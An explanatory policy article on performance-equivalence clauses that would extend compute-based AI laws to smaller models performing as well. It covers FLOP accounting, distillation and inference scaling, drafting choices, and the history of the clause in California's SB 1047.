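# Performance-equivalence clauses: extending compute-based AI rules to smaller models that perform as well

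## Training compute as a legal threshold, and the capable models it leaves out

Several laws on advanced AI apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) in the European Union and 10^26 in California. Legislators are concerned with what a model can do, which usually increases with the computation used to train it. But a developer can build a model below the threshold that performs as well as one above it, and a law based only on computation will not cover that model. One remedy is a performance-equivalence clause, which extends the law to models below the threshold that perform about as well as models above it. California's legislators considered such a clause in 2024, in a bill called SB 1047, and removed it within months.

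### What the number counts

A model consists of parameters, the numerical values that determine its output, and training adjusts those values as the model works through data. This takes arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole process, whereas a computer's speed is the number it can perform each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip that many AI data centres use, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week and need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25.

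One way to find the total is from the hardware: multiply the number of chips by the running time and by the speed they actually achieved. The other works from the design of the model. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, the usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives a small example from the European Commission: a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just as the formula predicts. The two methods seldom agree exactly. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training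 Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found an average difference of about 1.4 times. That is tolerable when the legal lines stand a factor of ten apart.

Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder. The explanatory recitals of the EU's AI Act include pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. That reason became weaker a year later, when Erben and colleagues reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the stages after pre-training.

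Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of training runs, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the 10^25 threshold. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data above the higher threshold of 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

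Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a training run from the price of renting chips. They divide the run's FLOP by the number of operations a chip completes in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent. They assume a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, which achieves 15–35% of that peak in pre-training and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those figures, 10^25 FLOP costs between $12 million and $56 million, and 10^26 costs ten times as much. This covers only the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and between 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies. A firm that can afford a run at 10^26 FLOP has therefore probably spent much more on the experiments leading up to it.

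### Why legislators chose it

Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists, so a legislator who wants safeguards in place during training needs an earlier signal, such as training compute. Developers have to reserve chips and plan large training runs in advance, and Erben and colleagues think developers would typically know one to three weeks before final pre-training begins that a model will cross a threshold. Total compute is also a single number that can be compared across companies, and a cloud provider that rents out the chips could check it without seeing inside the model.

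Training compute also correlated with the things legislators cared about. Researchers had found scaling laws, which show that a model's error in predicting text falls regularly as training compute rises, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written jointly with authors from Google DeepMind, puts pre-training at 90–99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its Act, and calls pre-training compute a reasonable proxy for capability at the time. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spared small companies. Heim and Koessler, who favour such thresholds, still describe compute as an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend using it as a first filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely.

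President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which is no longer in force, required companies to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to report their safety-test results and how they protected the models from theft. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 1047 used the executive order's threshold of 10^26 and added a performance-equivalence clause. The governor vetoed that bill, and SB 53, which the state enacted in 2025, kept the threshold without the clause.

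When California took up the question, no model that Epoch AI could identify had crossed the threshold. The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* (2024) put the threshold at no less than ten times the compute of any deployed model, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. That multiple was probably too high, since Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in February 2024, is 5 × 10^25, or half the threshold.

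### How a smaller model catches up

Judging whether one model performs as well as another requires a common test. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that developers and outside testers use to score models, usually by the share of correct answers. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult graduate-level science questions, and MATH Level 5 consists of the hardest problems in a collection from mathematics competitions. Once the best models answer nearly everything on a benchmark correctly, their scores no longer separate them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks reach this point within years or even months. They therefore combine many benchmarks statistically into one scale, so that models that never took the same test can be compared. A model's score on such a scale is called a capability index.

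On such tests, models can gain in four ways that a count of training operations registers poorly or misses altogether.

Better algorithms and better data raise what a developer gets from each operation, but a FLOP count doesn't reflect this. An operation spent on carefully chosen text adds as much to the count as one spent on junk. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B seems to illustrate the effect. It was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI also estimated its compute from its benchmark scores alone, using a curve fitted to other models, and got 1.5 × 10^25, above the threshold. That method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so this one case could be noise. There is little doubt about the general trend, though. Erben and colleagues describe a steady fall in the compute required for a given level of capability.

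Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. According to Epoch AI, an early example, the small language model DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the training compute. Most existing rules count only the compute used to train the student. Erben and colleagues would also count at least the compute the teacher uses to label data for the student, but they found no reliable way to assign the student a share of the teacher's own training. This is harder still when the teacher belongs to another developer. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. A developer in MiniMax's position would not know how much compute the teacher had used.

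Reinforcement learning is one of several methods, together called post-training, that are used after pre-training. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. It can improve a model far more than its share of the compute would suggest. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on MATH Level 5, while its o1 model, which had additional training in reasoning, scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI believes that o1 started from GPT-4o and that the additional training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though OpenAI has published neither fact. If that is right, the total rose from about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to little more than 4 × 10^25, and both models would fall below a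 legal threshold of 10^26. Some of the gain, however, came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered.

That longer reasoning happens when the model is used, so it does not count as training compute. With a larger token budget, an AI agent can plan, check its work and try again. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the effect on cybersecurity tasks, grading each task by how long a skilled person would need for it. One recent model could manage tasks of around 40 minutes with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of around four hours with the same reliability when given 50 million. Extra tokens do not help everywhere, and on a healthcare benchmark every model levelled off within its usual budget. The larger model can also be given more tokens, so a smaller model catches up this way only when its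 user pays for more computation than the larger model's user does. Because performance varies with the token budget, a model has no single level of performance for a law to refer to unless someone also fixes that budget.

### What a drafter can do about the gap

The simplest response to this gap is to accept it. Erben and colleagues came close to this position in 2025, when they recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26. They argued that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator can properly examine only a limited number. They would set the threshold to cover the ten or twenty most advanced models and leave out the rest, relying on the Commission's separate power to add individual models that fall below the threshold. The case for accepting the gap depends on the most capable models also having the largest training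 runs.

That is no longer a safe assumption, and one response is to lower the threshold. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that since June of that year it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. A lower threshold keeps the certainty of a compute-based rule, but it also covers large models that are no longer remarkable, such as GPT-4 from 2023. It would apply to models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which could bring in smaller companies unless the law exempts them in some other way. It will also need lowering again as training methods improve, even though the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed even 10^26 FLOP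 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

The remaining option is to keep the compute threshold and add a clause about performance, as early versions of SB 1047 did. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the bill, defines a covered model as one above 10^26 operations, or one that could reasonably be expected to have "similar performance capabilities as assessed by commonly used benchmarks". Such a clause addresses ability directly instead of using compute as a proxy, so it can cover a model that became capable by any of the four routes. But it gives up the early certainty that made compute attractive. A developer can add up its planned operations before training starts, but can measure benchmark scores only afterwards. Because SB 1047 imposed duties before training began, developers would have had to forecast how well a model would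 score to know whether the law applied to them. The EU instead gave that judgement to its regulator, the Commission, which can decide that a particular model below 10^25 operations has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

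## What a performance-equivalence clause says, part by part

A performance-equivalence clause gives a law with a compute threshold a second test. The law covers a model m if

C(m) > T  or  P(m) ≥ R(T, t₀) − δ

where

- C(m) is the model's training compute, and T is the compute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP;
- P(m) is the model's score on the chosen yardstick, which may be one benchmark, several, or a capability index;
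- R(T, t₀) is the reference model's score on the same yardstick, the reference model being a real or hypothetical model trained with T operations by the methods of the reference date, t₀;
- δ is the margin, the number of points by which a model may fall short of the reference model and still count as its equal.

The clause joins the compute test and the performance test with "or", so it can only extend the law to more models. A model above T stays covered no matter how badly it performs.

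Points on a benchmark are an awkward unit, since five points on one test may represent much more progress than five on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert them into compute. They looked at techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. They call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP performs, thanks to some technique, like a model trained with 10^26 FLOP without it, the gain is 5. Writing g for a model's gain over the methods of the reference date, and leaving out the margin, the performance test becomes

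g × C(m) ≥ T

In this form the clause is a compute threshold adjusted for efficiency. Davidson and colleagues estimated gains above 5 for most of the techniques they surveyed, and above 20 for some, but they worked from other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single figure. The gain also varies greatly between benchmarks. InstructGPT, a method of training on human examples and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. So g has no definite value until someone chooses a benchmark.

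### What the drafter has to choose

Suppose a law has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and also covers any model that "at release scores within five points of a typical model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, on a capability index, according to its developer's tests". The typical 2024 model scores 100. In 2026 a developer releases a model that was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 97, so the law covers it. Each row of the table changes one part of the wording, and with any one of these changes the law would no longer cover the model. All the numbers are invented.

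| Part | Original wording | Replacement | Why the model is now outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | "a typical model" | "the best model" | The best such model would have scored 110 |
| Reference date | "in 2024" | "in the year of release" | A typical model trained by 2026 methods would score 120 |
| Yardstick | "on a capability index" | "on every benchmark in the index" | The model trails by 20 points on one benchmark |
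| Margin | "within five points of" | "at least as high as" | 97 is less than 100 |
| Standard of proof | "scores" | "was likely, on a forecast made before training, to score" | The developer's forecast was 90 |
| Who decides | "according to its developer's tests" | "according to the regulator's tests" | The regulator has not tested it yet |
| Timing | "at release" | "at the end of pre-training" | It scored only 80 before post-training |

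The law needs to specify more than the reference model's training compute, because one developer may use 10^26 FLOP well and another may waste most of it. If the law said "any model trained with 10^26 FLOP", a smaller model would only have to match the worst such model to be covered, so the law would cover many weak models. Davidson and colleagues avoid this by assuming compute-optimal training, meaning that no smaller amount of compute would have given the same performance. A drafter could instead name a real model, which testers can examine for as long as its developer keeps that version available. But the named model may have used much more or less compute than T, in which case the two halves of the law would set different standards.

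The reference date determines whether the clause widens over time. With a fixed date, R stays the same while developers learn to reach it with less compute, so the effective threshold falls. With a moving date ("in the year of release"), the reference model benefits from every general improvement in methods. A developer with ordinary methods then still needs about T operations to match it, and the performance test adds only models that are unusually good for their compute.

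"Similar" is a vague margin, and read literally, it would also exclude a model that is far better than the reference model. The April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) avoided the second problem with "similar or greater performance" but gave no number. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal for a government register of models, does give one. It would have developers file a complete new entry when a version exceeds the previous best in its family by 20% on measures such as model size. A percentage works for size but not for most benchmarks, because their scores have a maximum. A score 20% above 85 out of 100 would be 102. A margin in points has a different drawback, since the last five points are usually harder to gain than five in the middle of the scale. It may be better to state the margin in compute, as in "performs at least as well as a model trained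 with half of T".

A clause that requires measured scores can't govern training itself, because the scores come too late. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that a law can still impose duties between training and release. A clause can instead rely on forecasts, but which models it covers then depends on its exact wording. "Could reasonably be expected to match" covers a model with a modest chance of matching, while "is likely to match" requires better than even odds. Both standards are objective, so a developer's sincere but unreasonable belief that its model will fall short is no defence.

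Timing is also difficult because a model's performance can change after its release. Davidson and colleagues found that the techniques they surveyed typically require less than 1% of the original training compute, so many people other than the developer have enough compute to apply them. If the law covers only performance at release, it misses these improvements. If it applies "at any time", an outsider's new tool could bring a developer under the law even though the developer did nothing.

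A developer can decide immediately, but it has an interest in staying outside the law. A regulator has no such interest, but it may take months to act, and in the United States it also needs clear authority. *Legal Considerations* imagines a federal statute with SB 1047's clause and an agency that announces each year how much compute now counts as equivalent. If the statute did not expressly give the agency that power, a developer could challenge the figure in court. Such a challenge has been more likely to succeed since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the rule that courts must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Even if the statute expressly let the agency update the compute figure, the agency might not be allowed to consider anything except compute.

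### Devices that resemble it

Laws on advanced AI use several other tests that are easy to confuse with a performance-equivalence clause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds serve different functions and cannot replace one another.

A test for dangerous abilities checks whether a model can do particular harmful tasks. President Biden's executive order, besides its compute threshold, described a class of models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. A performance-equivalence clause instead covers any model, even a harmless one, that is generally as good as the reference model. SB 1047 used both in sequence. Its compute and performance tests determined which developers had to assess their models, and a separate definition of "hazardous capability" determined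 what they had to look for.

A definition relative to today's best models has no T and no t₀. For example, the EU's AI Act refers to capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it does not read this as a fixed level. An unchanged older model can therefore drop out of the category as the best models improve. Under a clause with a fixed reference date, that model would remain covered, and newer and smaller models would join it.

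A rule based on descent covers a model because it was made from another model. SB 1047 defined a "derivative model" to include any copy of another model, modified or not, but not a model trained entirely independently. The Commission uses a compute threshold: as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Such rules apply to a modified copy even if the changes have made it worse, but not to an independent model that performs just as well as the original, which is the case a performance-equivalence clause is meant to cover.

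A cost or revenue test usually narrows a rule's coverage, because lawmakers join it to the compute test with "and". The final version of SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations* notes that this cost floor narrowed the bill's coverage, whereas the earlier performance test had widened it. Over time, cheaper chips would have taken models below the cost floor, while better algorithms would have brought models up to a fixed level of performance. A revenue test depends on the company, not the model. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* notes that California's SB 53 reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, so two companies could release equally capable models and have different duties.

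### Four hard cases

The first example is a small model distilled from a much larger one and trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the European and the Californian threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer counts the operations used to generate private training data, including discarded samples, but not those used to train the larger model. Whether the performance test covers the small model depends on how much it has learned from the larger one. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a small model on a larger model's detailed explanations improves performance across a range of benchmarks as much as using about 10 times more training compute. With that gain, the small model would perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a clause tied to 10^25 FLOP would cover it but one tied to 10^26 would not.

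Distilled models could still escape the clause because of its wording. SB 1047's performance test applied to a model trained with computing power "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected" to match the reference model. The developer of a distilled model could argue that nobody would expect such performance from 5 × 10^24 FLOP alone, and that the model owes its ability to its teacher model. To cover distilled models, a clause should test a model's actual performance rather than the performance expected from its training compute.

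Even then, the clause would not cover many small models. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, simulated the computing power needed for disinformation networks, voice-cloning fraud, sexual extortion and similar schemes, and found that nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware using open models. A model can be good enough for fraud while performing far below one trained with 10^26 FLOP, so a clause set at that level is the wrong way to address this kind of harm.

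A biology model can be dangerous and still do badly on general benchmarks. ESM3 designs proteins by filling in the rest when a user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective and that other researchers think such tools add little to the real risk. They report training compute of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. That figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion, because the usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the smallest on the 771 billion tokens they report. Both figures are below the compute threshold. ESM3 does not meet the performance test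 either, because it takes no input in human language and so could not attempt most general benchmarks.

If the clause compared models on protein design, it would cover ESM3, which would probably beat a general model at that task. But if the law accepted any specialised benchmark, it would also cover chess programs. A test for dangerous abilities or a separate compute threshold would suit this case better. The 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The largest ESM3 model would have exceeded it, but if the formula is right, the smallest, which anyone can download, would not have.

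The third case is a model that matches the reference model only when it uses far more computation per task. P(m) then becomes P(m, b), where b is the computation used on each task. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a simple hypothesis in which halving the training compute and doubling the computation at use leaves performance unchanged. If that held without limit, a model trained with a thousandth of T could match the reference model by using a thousand times as much computation per task, and a clause that did not fix b would cover almost every model. In practice, the benefit of extra computation levels off. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase, but adds that developers are quickly learning to use larger budgets. It suggests that OpenAI's deep research agent may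 already have outperformed a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP while technically remaining below that threshold.

The drafter therefore has to set b for both models. "The same number of tokens per task" is easy to check but ignores how much computation each token takes. "The same computation per task" favours small models, because a dense model with a tenth of the parameters needs about a tenth of the operations for each token and can write about ten times as much for the same total. Equal computation is probably the better comparison for ordinary users, who care what they get for their money. A legislator worried about a well-funded attacker might choose a higher budget for the smaller model. "As the developer offers it to customers" works for a model that the developer runs itself, but not for one that people can download and run for as long as they like.

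Finally, a model may beat the reference model on nine benchmarks out of ten and lose on the last. If the law requires it to match on every benchmark, the model is not covered, and a developer could deliberately avoid coverage by neglecting one skill that its customers do not need. If matching on one benchmark is enough, the law also covers models that are strong in only one narrow area. Using the average score avoids both extremes but makes the result depend on the size of the loss. If the model wins by two points on each of the nine benchmarks and loses by 10 on the tenth, it is 0.8 points ahead on average, and with no margin the law covers it. If it loses by 25 on the tenth, it is 0.7 points behind and the law does not cover it. A capability index gives benchmarks different weights, so whoever sets the weights may decide such a case without intending to. As introduced, SB 1047 also covered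 a model that fell short on a specific benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability". This prevents a single weak result from excluding a strong model, but someone must then judge what counts as general capability.

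## The clause in California's SB 1047, from introduction to removal

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and three advocacy groups sponsored it. The journalist Eric He reported in *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* (2024) that one of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, had the most influence on the bill's rules for developers. Those rules applied to models that nobody had yet built, which Eric He thought might limit the opposition.

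LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill: the original, ten amended texts and the final text of 3 September. Only the first six contained a performance-equivalence clause. The table shows the main changes to the definition of "covered model", excluding the separate rules for fine-tuned models.

| Version | Compute test | Performance test |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | Similar expected performance on common benchmarks, or similar general capability despite a weaker result on one benchmark |
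| 20 March | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | Similar or greater expected performance on common benchmarks, compared with a model trained "in 2024" |
| 8 April | More than 10^26 operations | As on 20 March |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | None |
| 20 June | As on 5 June, but a regulator can change the number of operations from 2027 | None |
| 3 September | As on 20 June, with the power held by the Government Operations Agency | None |

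### How three tests became two

The February bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model above that threshold on the benchmarks commonly used for the most advanced models, "as determined by industry best practices and relevant standard setting organizations", and a model that fell "below the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but was "of otherwise similar general capability".

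The general-capability test did not specify a year, a benchmark or who would judge. It also referred to a threshold on a benchmark, although the bill set no such threshold. Eric He understandably guessed in his summary that the phrase meant the 10^26 threshold, but the text did not say so. The Foundation for American Innovation objected on 29 May that a smaller model could do worse than a leading one on any given benchmark and still be covered, and urged legislators to delete the wording.

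Wiener had already deleted the general-capability test ten weeks earlier, in the amendment of 20 March. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version lists only compute and benchmark performance as grounds for coverage. California prints each amended bill with every change from the previous version marked, and the next version, dated 8 April, marks only one change to the definition of a covered model, the removal of a date. The test must therefore have been gone by 20 March. The bill had its first committee hearing on 2 April, so the deletion was probably Wiener's own decision and not a committee's demand.

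The same amendment reworded the benchmark test, changing "similar performance" to "similar or greater performance" and removing the reference to best practices and standard-setting organisations. It also changed the February bill's description of benchmarks, which had quantified "the performance" of leading models, to say "the general performance". The word "general" may be all that remains of the general-capability test. A model with one poor result could still match the reference model in general performance, but only as measured by benchmarks.

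After these changes, the definition did not specify who would decide what counted as similar. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that regulators would decide. In practice, developers would have had to make the first judgement, and a court would have reviewed it if the state's attorney general sued.

### A date in the wrong place

The February definition used the words "in 2024" only once, after the figure of 10^26, and the performance comparison relied on them for its date. When Wiener split the two tests into separate paragraphs in March, he gave the performance test its own "in 2024" but left the original in the compute test. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in a footnote that the original wording was left over from earlier drafting and that Wiener had agreed to remove it.

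Read literally, the leftover date could have limited the compute test to models trained during 2024. An ordinary California bill passed that year would take effect only in January 2025. The compute test would then have missed a model trained in 2025 with ten times the threshold, and only the bill's performance test could have covered the largest models. A summary of the introduced bill on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, repeated the date as part of the threshold without comment.

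Only the performance test needed a reference date, because the compute threshold was fixed at 10^26 operations. The 8 April text therefore kept "in 2024" only in the performance test. The next three amendments, on 16 April, 30 April and 16 May, did not change that test, and the Senate passed the bill with it in late May by 32 votes to 1.

### The April wording, phrase by phrase

The April clause is a single sentence of just over 60 words. It begins with "a quantity of computing power sufficiently large", so, as worded, coverage depends directly on the compute and only indirectly on the model's ability. The clause sets no minimum quantity, and the rest of the sentence determines what counts as large enough.

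The next condition was that the model "could reasonably be expected" to perform at a certain level. The clause did not specify when to apply this objective standard. The bill imposed duties before training, when training ended and before release, and a developer's reasonable expectation could differ at each point. If a model turned out much better than forecast, the law might not have covered its developer when training began but might have done so by the end. The bill excused honest mistakes reported within 30 days of the end of training, but only mistakes about an exemption for safer models. The definition had no such allowance for a developer that wrongly believed its model was not covered.

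The clause required "similar or greater" performance but gave no margin in points or percentages. The comparison was with "an artificial intelligence model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, which could mean any such model, including the worst. There was also no upper limit on operations, so a model trained with 10^27 would fit the description. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary broadly in favour of the bill, treats the reference model as the expected result of a state-of-the-art training run of 10^26 operations. It argues that nobody would want one badly trained model to lower the standard for everyone, and that the clause was surely not meant to lapse if no developer crossed the threshold in 2024.

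No model in Epoch AI's data crossed the threshold until February 2025. No model released in 2024 could therefore serve as the reference model, so the clause could work only with a hypothetical one.

The clause also did not specify a date within 2024, as *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* notes. It recommends writing 31 December into the text if that was the intention. The date could have mattered a great deal, because in September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which scored far higher than GPT-4o on science and mathematics. Part of this gain came from additional training in reasoning, which a reference model trained by the methods of December might have had but one trained by the methods of January would have lacked.

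The clause compares models on benchmarks commonly used to measure the "general performance" of the most advanced foundation models (large models suited to many tasks). The plural and the word "general" suggest an overall comparison. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* also takes this view, and says that a clause triggered by success on any one benchmark would have been too broad. But the text neither lists the benchmarks nor specifies the year in which they must be in common use. By 2026 developers might commonly use a benchmark that did not exist in 2024, and no 2024 model would have a published score on it.

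According to the same commentary, the definition probably covered no model then available, and the borderline case was the largest version of Llama 3, which Meta had not yet released. Epoch AI later estimated that this model's training compute was well below the threshold, so only the performance test could have covered it.

### Expected performance or tested performance

The April sentence mentions both computing power and benchmark scores, and lawyers could have disagreed about which determines whether a model is covered. On one reading, a model is covered if it was trained with enough compute that a reasonable person would expect it to match the reference model. On the other, it is covered if its benchmark scores show that it does.

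Let Q(C, t) be the score that a typical developer would expect from training compute C with the methods of year t. R(10^26, 2024) is again the reference model's score and P(m) the score of model m. Leaving out the margin, the two readings are

expected performance: Q(C(m), t) ≥ R(10^26, 2024)

tested performance: P(m) ≥ R(10^26, 2024)

Under the expected-performance reading, the clause works as another compute threshold. The threshold is the amount of compute with which a typical developer in a given year would expect to match the reference model. Every model trained with more than that amount is covered, however well it performs. Under the tested-performance reading, coverage depends on each model's own test results, regardless of the compute used to train it.

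Suppose a typical developer in 2026 needs 3 × 10^25 operations to match a reference model that scores 100 (the figures are invented). One company uses 4 × 10^25 operations on poor data, and its model scores 90. Another uses 2 × 10^25 operations with great skill, and its model scores 104. The expected-performance reading covers only the first company's model, while the tested-performance reading covers only the second's.

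Both the grammar and the bill's history support the expected-performance reading. The February text covered a model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" and did not mention how much compute the model's own training had used. Wiener later added the words about a sufficiently large quantity of computing power. Courts generally assume that added words have an effect, and these would have none if test scores alone decided coverage.

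The California Legislature's April text of the bill required the operator of any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second to check on customers using enough computing resources to train a covered model. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, so an operator could look out for customers who used the whole cluster for that long. If an effective threshold determined coverage, the operator could in principle estimate a shorter period. But if coverage depended on the finished model's scores, the operator could not tell from computing time alone whether the duty applied.

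Summaries of the bill nevertheless tended to describe a test of performance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary leaves out the words about sufficient compute. The supporters' campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, describes coverage as extending to "other models with similar capabilities". *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* argues that legislators used compute only as the best available approximation of advanced capabilities, which implies that the bill should cover a strong model even if it needed less compute. A court might have given weight to that purpose because, according to Eric He, the bill as introduced contained an instruction to construe it liberally to achieve its aims.

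A middle reading is that "reasonably expected" means what a reasonable developer would expect given its knowledge of its own data and methods, and often results from smaller training runs. If so, 2 × 10^25 operations might be "sufficiently large" for a skilled company but not for a typical one. This reading would have brought the other two much closer together, but it would still have missed a model that performed better than its developer expected, at least until the first test results came in.

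The wording seems to refer to expected performance, but that reading poorly serves the purpose of a performance-equivalence clause. The models that a compute threshold wrongly leaves out are mostly those that perform unusually well for their compute, and a test based on typical results would leave out many of them too. Legislators could have settled the question with a short rewording, such as "the model performs at least as well as". They removed the clause before it could become law, so no court had to choose between the readings.

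### The amendment of 5 June

Once the bill reached the Assembly, California's lower house, Wiener amended it again. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that he did so to address concerns raised by industry groups. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the version of 5 June, shows the whole performance test as deleted text. In its place stands a cost floor, joined to the compute threshold with "and". Where K(m) is the cost of the training compute, the definition changed from

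C(m) > 10^26 or P(m) ≥ R(10^26, 2024)

to

C(m) > 10^26 and K(m) > $100 million

with the performance test written here in its tested form.

The $100 million cost floor counted only the computing power used for training, not salaries, data or earlier experiments. The bill valued that computing power at the "average market prices of cloud compute", so a company with its own data centre had to work out what renting the same computation would have cost, regardless of what it had paid for its chips. Developers made this assessment themselves, but it had to be reasonable. From 2026 the $100 million was to rise each year with California's consumer prices.

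In June the text called for an assessment "at the time of training", which could mean any moment in a run lasting months. The final version used market prices at the start of training. A developer could multiply its planned operations by a known price to find out before training whether the law applied, whereas under the performance test it could not be sure in advance.

The cost floor would have excluded few models at first. Denain and Wu estimate that 10^26 operations cost between $120 million and $560 million, so nearly every model above the compute threshold would also have cost more than $100 million. The floor would have excluded some of these models only if computation became about a sixth cheaper than the lowest estimate. Almost all of the immediate change in coverage therefore came from deleting the performance test.

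After 5 June, the cost floor in the definition let supporters promise simply that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The campaign page had already described models above 10^26 operations, and others of similar capability, as costing that much. This was not certain for the smaller models, because a model that matches a larger one with a tenth of the compute may also cost a tenth as much.

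Wiener could have given the same guarantee and still kept the performance test by applying the cost floor to both tests. At Denain and Wu's prices, $100 million buys between 1.8 × 10^25 and 8.3 × 10^25 operations. The performance test would then have covered strong models trained with between that amount and 10^26 operations, and exempted cheaper ones. The clause would have been much narrower than the April version.

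After the deletion, the exemption for safer models still required lower scores on all the benchmarks "relevant under subdivision (f)", but that subdivision, which defined a covered model, no longer mentioned any benchmarks. The mismatch did not last long, because the Assembly's privacy committee proposed removing the exemption two weeks later.

### What regulators could still change

That committee also proposed a way to keep the compute threshold up to date. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill for a hearing on 18 June, describes amendments that would let a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, revise the threshold from 2027. The committee stressed that only the legislature could change the $100 million floor.

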